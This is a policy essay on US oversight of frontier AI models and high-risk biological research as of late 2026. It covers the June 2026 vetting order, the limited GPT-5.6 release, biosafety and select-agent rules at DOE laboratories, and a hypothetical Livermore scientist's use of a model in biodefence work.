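Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the leading role in vetting models before release to agencies other than NIST, which is only consulted. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval.

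Officials had considered a stronger order, and earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign a nearly identical order, then cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China.

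The NSA's threshold depends on a model's cyber capabilities, and the order does not mention biology. A model could be exceptionally good at virology and still not meet the threshold. The most capable general models tend to be strong in both fields, so the order will probably cover many of the models that worry biosecurity experts, but it does not require officials to test those models' biological capabilities. The administration had warned in July 2025 that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. It finished the detailed framework by 3 August 2026, but an official would not describe the contents to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), so biology may have been added at that stage.

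### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI tested the new arrangement, which was not yet ready, by limiting GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers at the government's request. It did not name the customers. Officials had already seen the model's capabilities and OpenAI's release plans, which the company had shown them, and Altman had discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June.

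Accounts differ on how much the government decided. According to a Reuters report in TechCentral, OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the administration approved the partners. Altman's complaint fits the second account better. He thought extensive safety testing was reasonable, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the step temporary and did not want it to become "the long-term default".

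The June order did not require any of this. It offered developers a voluntary process, which agencies had until the start of August to design. But two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing a request could have worse consequences.

Altman's objection is strongest where the choice of customers has no published basis. Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners. A public-health laboratory left off the list therefore could not show that officials had treated it unfairly. Outsiders also could not easily check the government's technical reasons. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read an analysis of the Amazon research behind the action against Anthropic's Fable 5 and told reporters he had found no risks beyond those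 other public models already posed.

The government may know which hospitals or utilities most need an early warning about a model that can find software flaws. That justifies letting officials propose customers, but it is a weaker reason to let them veto others, especially when the customer is a biologist and the danger is cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 did not stay restricted for long, and by August agencies could use it through ChatGPT Enterprise.

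### Approvals for work with dangerous organisms

The biology rules are older and have more force. Most start with an institutional biosafety committee, a group at the research institution that reviews proposed experiments and the precautions around them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires one wherever it supports research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed extending this requirement to research with natural human pathogens, toxins and other hazards, under a new policy that would replace its current guidelines. NIH took comments until 19 October, and the current guidelines apply until NIH finishes the new policy.

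DOE's rule for its contractors is already broader than NIH's. eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 851*, a section of the federal code of regulations, requires a contractor to have a committee that reviews any work with disease-causing agents and checks whether the site's security and emergency plans account for it. Every year the contractor must also send DOE's local office a list of the agents it holds. eCFR's *§ 851.24 Functional areas* makes compliance mandatory.

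These committees were designed to prevent accidents. At Berkeley Lab, the standard assessment starts with how hazardous the material is, who it could infect or harm, and how it could reach them. A chatbot's answer about a virus would raise no concern on any of these factors because it doesn't contain the virus itself.

Stricter rules apply to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous, such as those that cause anthrax and plague. Any institution that wants to keep one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture. The institution must also submit a plan describing the hazards of each agent and the safeguards for staff and the public (eCFR). People who handle the agents need government background checks, and some experiments need separate approval.

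At a DOE laboratory, the head of the local DOE office must also review and agree to each registration before the application goes to the programme. The Department of Energy's *Conduct and Approval of Select Agent and Toxin Work* (2013) banned work at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, at all DOE sites. It also required that the head of the local office be "fully informed" about any work with select agents, including the most secret projects. DOE replaced this policy in 2016 with the current version, which has the same title (Keeler, 2016), and it is unclear whether those two provisions survived. The current version has no contractor requirements document, the attachment DOE normally uses to bind the companies that run its laboratories, so it seems to direct DOE's own officials.

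Contractors can be punished for breaking the binding rules. In 2007 Livermore agreed to pay $450,000 over a 2005 anthrax shipment that broke the select-agent rules. DOE can also issue violation notices under its biosafety rule. The NNSA administrator signs the notices for NNSA laboratories, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 851* (2012), so the official who penalises Livermore also leads the agency that sponsors much of its work.

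### The new policy on dangerous research

Biosafety committees assess whether an experiment could hurt someone by accident, while policies on dual-use research govern whether it should be done at all, since the result might be too dangerous. In May 2024 the US government issued a dual-use policy that covered research open to misuse and set stricter rules for work that could produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump had signed an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it and suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous.

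The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To count, research must have, or pose a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes and be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist a treatment or vaccine, and recreating an extinct one. Unlike its predecessor, the policy does not depend on a list of organisms.

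Research that could have such an outcome may still receive funding, but only after a new national review board examines it. A scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared to be in neither category, and a laboratory can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years if a statement is false.

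The policy applies to contractor-run laboratories because it defines principal investigators to include researchers at "government-owned, contractor-operated" facilities, whether or not the government employs them. It therefore covers a biologist at Livermore, who works for a private company.

The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research treats AI much more leniently than laboratory work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design a new form of a dangerous organism, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House science office will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives that group no power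 over a model or a project.

Limiting the rules to physical organisms is defensible, because a ban on dangerous calculations would be hard to enforce and would stop much vaccine research, which depends on predicting how a virus might change. But this limit leaves the computer work largely to the discretion of scientists and their employers, and it makes the checks at the point where a design becomes an organism more important. One of those checks is screening by companies that make DNA to order. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and others asked lawmakers to make such screening mandatory.

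Some experts think the policy restricts laboratory work too much. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports their concern that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The policy partly addresses this concern, since it does not prohibit developing countermeasures and lets agencies request a 30-day review in an emergency or for work critical to national security.

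### What is in force, and for whom

The policy replaced the 2024 one immediately, but much of what it requires was due later. Agencies had until about 18 October to create the review board and until about 17 November to send guidance to research institutions. Laboratories have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The funding suspension of May 2025 continues for each agency until that agency has issued guidance and the review system exists. It is unclear whether DOE had issued its guidance by late November, so its laboratories may still have been under the suspension.

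| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Does it bind the company that runs Livermore? |
|---|---|---|
| AI order of October 2023 | Revoked | No |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | Unclear | Only through DOE, if it still applies |
| OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | In force, as far as is known | Only through DOE, and not for national security systems |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Voluntary | No; they are with developers |
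| Vetting order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | No; it concerns developers |
| DOE biosafety rule | In force | Yes, directly |
| Select-agent rules | In force | Yes, if it holds a listed agent |
| NIH guidelines | In force; replacement in draft | If NIH supports its research |
| Policy of July 2026 | In force; guidance due | Yes |
| Funding suspension of May 2025 | Continues until the new system is ready | Yes |

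Every rule in the table that binds the company directly is about biology. The order that created the Genesis Mission adds vetting for users of its platform but no review of the biology they do there.

### Following one request at Livermore

Suppose a Livermore scientist is developing a new antibiotic against plague, in case someone releases the bacterium deliberately. Before spending years on the drug, she asks a frontier model to help her work out how easily the bacterium could become resistant to it. Any regulator considering the drug for approval would also want to know this.

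She begins by asking it to compare ten candidate drugs using published results. None of the biology rules requires anyone to review this, and there is little reason why they should. She picks the best candidate and asks which genetic changes might protect plague from it. This question is about making a dangerous organism resist treatment, one of the seven outcomes in the July policy, but the policy does not forbid it because she is only asking a computer. Whether she gets an answer depends on where the developer set the model's refusal boundary.

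Then she asks the model to plan an experiment in which living plague bacteria would be exposed to the drug, to see whether resistant ones emerge. The plan has no legal effect while it stays on her screen. When she puts it into a proposal, several bodies become involved:

- She must declare whether the work could be dangerous gain-of-function research. It could, so she and Livermore's review group analyse the risks and benefits.
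- If DOE wants to fund it, the two must also write a plan for preventing a dangerous result, and the national board then reviews the project. The board should normally take no more than 90 days.
- Livermore's biosafety committee checks the containment, equipment and training.
- The Federal Select Agent Program may have to approve the experiment, because its rules restrict some work that makes a listed organism resistant to drugs.

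If DOE's part of the new system was not ready in late November, the suspension would probably have stopped the experiment before the board saw it. The reviewers might also tell her to use a harmless relative of the plague bacterium instead, which could answer much of her question.

All these bodies examine the experiment fairly thoroughly, but none has to read her conversation with the model, and the policy does not require her to mention that she used one. If the model invented a precaution or left one out, the biosafety committee would have to notice the mistake in the finished proposal. The committee is well placed to catch a wrong containment level, but it could miss a plausible error in the biology.

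The model itself gets much less official attention. Its developer tested it and decided which requests it should refuse. CAISI may have tested it too, if the developer agreed. For a cloud service, FedRAMP reviewers checked how the system protects data, and the NSA may have assessed the model's hacking ability. No public body had to decide whether the model was suitable for planning work on plague.

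Who could see the conversation depends on which product she used:

| Product | Who could read her prompts | Who is expected to look for biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Enterprise | Livermore's managers, through activity logs; Anthropic, under its terms | Anthropic, under its own policy |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI, if it keeps the prompts; Livermore, if it keeps records | OpenAI and Livermore, under the access terms |
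| o3 on Venado | Whoever holds the machine's logs | Nobody that the laboratories have named |

No law or federal policy in the earlier table assigns the job in any of these cases. A company's promise to monitor can be useful, but customers can sometimes negotiate exceptions, and the company can change its policy.

The rules have their clearest gap if the scientist stops after her second question. She then has a list of changes that might make plague harder to treat, but there is no proposal to trigger a review. This is harmless in her case, and nobody reviews a talk with a colleague or an afternoon in the library either. Requiring approval for every such question would slow biodefence work for little benefit. But a colleague might remember an odd series of questions and mention it to someone, whereas questions put to a model will be noticed only if somebody has set up monitoring and reads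 the alerts.

Connecting the two systems at the laboratory would be a modest fix. The biosafety committee could ask scientists to disclose any part of a protocol that a model wrote, and a biologist from outside the project could read a sample of prompts about select agents. DOE could require both steps through its contracts, without a new law, though committees already have plenty to review and someone would have to pay for the biologist's time.

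### Secret biodefence and the weapons treaty

The public could not see a review conducted on a classified network, even if it were well run. That secrecy makes it harder for a country to convince others that it is keeping its promise not to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents unless their type and quantity can be justified by protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether the treaty allows a project therefore depends largely on the project's purpose, which the treaty has no inspectors to check.

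Defensive and offensive research can look alike. To find out whether a vaccine would work against an altered pathogen, scientists may need to predict the alteration and perhaps make it. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the vaccine. Officials argued that all three projects were defensive and lawful. Critics replied that the United States would have been alarmed to discover the same projects in another country.

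AI could make this kind of misunderstanding more likely. A team with a classified model could explore hundreds of ways to alter a pathogen without a production facility or any lab work, so very little would be visible from outside. A rival that learned of the project from a leak would know only the most alarming part, and might start a similar programme to protect itself.

The treaty probably does not forbid the computer work, because it covers agents and a predicted mutation is not an agent. But it does not define "develop", so designing an agent in order to make it later could count as an early stage of development. That would depend on the scientists' purpose, and their prompts might be the best evidence of it. A government that keeps the prompts and has someone independent review them could at least satisfy itself that its defensive programme is in fact defensive.

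Still, there are good reasons to keep such work secret. An attacker who read that a certain change defeats a stockpiled vaccine would know what to make, and replacing the vaccine may take years. Even the prompts are sensitive, and publishing them would be reckless, because they show which threats the government fears and where it thinks its defences are weak. People can reasonably disagree about whether anyone outside the programme should see them, and about how much the public can learn without the technical details.

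The July policy helps a little. It contains no exemption for classified projects, so secret work that could be dangerous should also go to the review board. The board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy does not specify that the names will be public. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that could harm national security. The board is independent of the scientists, but federal agencies set it up and government officials sit on it, so it may not reassure a suspicious foreign government.

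### Inspectors general, GAO and Congress

Several bodies can look into secret work without making it public. DOE's inspector general audits the department and its contractors and can send staff with security clearances. The office's findings have already changed how the laboratories handle pathogens. In February 2001 it found that DOE's work with select agents lacked coordination and federal oversight, and that year the department told its contractors to set up biosafety committees. The inspector general's job is now less secure, because President Trump dismissed DOE's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

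The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president cannot direct what it investigates. It also has staff with clearances, but it has more trouble getting information from intelligence agencies than from DOE. Both offices usually examine a programme after it has run for some time, so they could find out whether Livermore's managers read the logs they were supposed to read, but they would not act in time to stop a bad experiment.

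Congress has the most power. Its committees approve NNSA's budget, receive classified briefings and can demand reports. The July policy's ban on dangerous research reaches only institutions that receive federal funding, so Congress would have to act to extend it to others. Under that policy, agencies send their detailed annual reports to the White House, and Congress would have to ask for them.

Congress could ask for numbers that reveal little: how many classified biology projects used a frontier model, how often someone outside the project reviewed the prompts, and how many reviews led to a change. GAO could check the figures on site. Its auditors could also find out who reviews Venado's logs, without disclosing what any scientist had asked.
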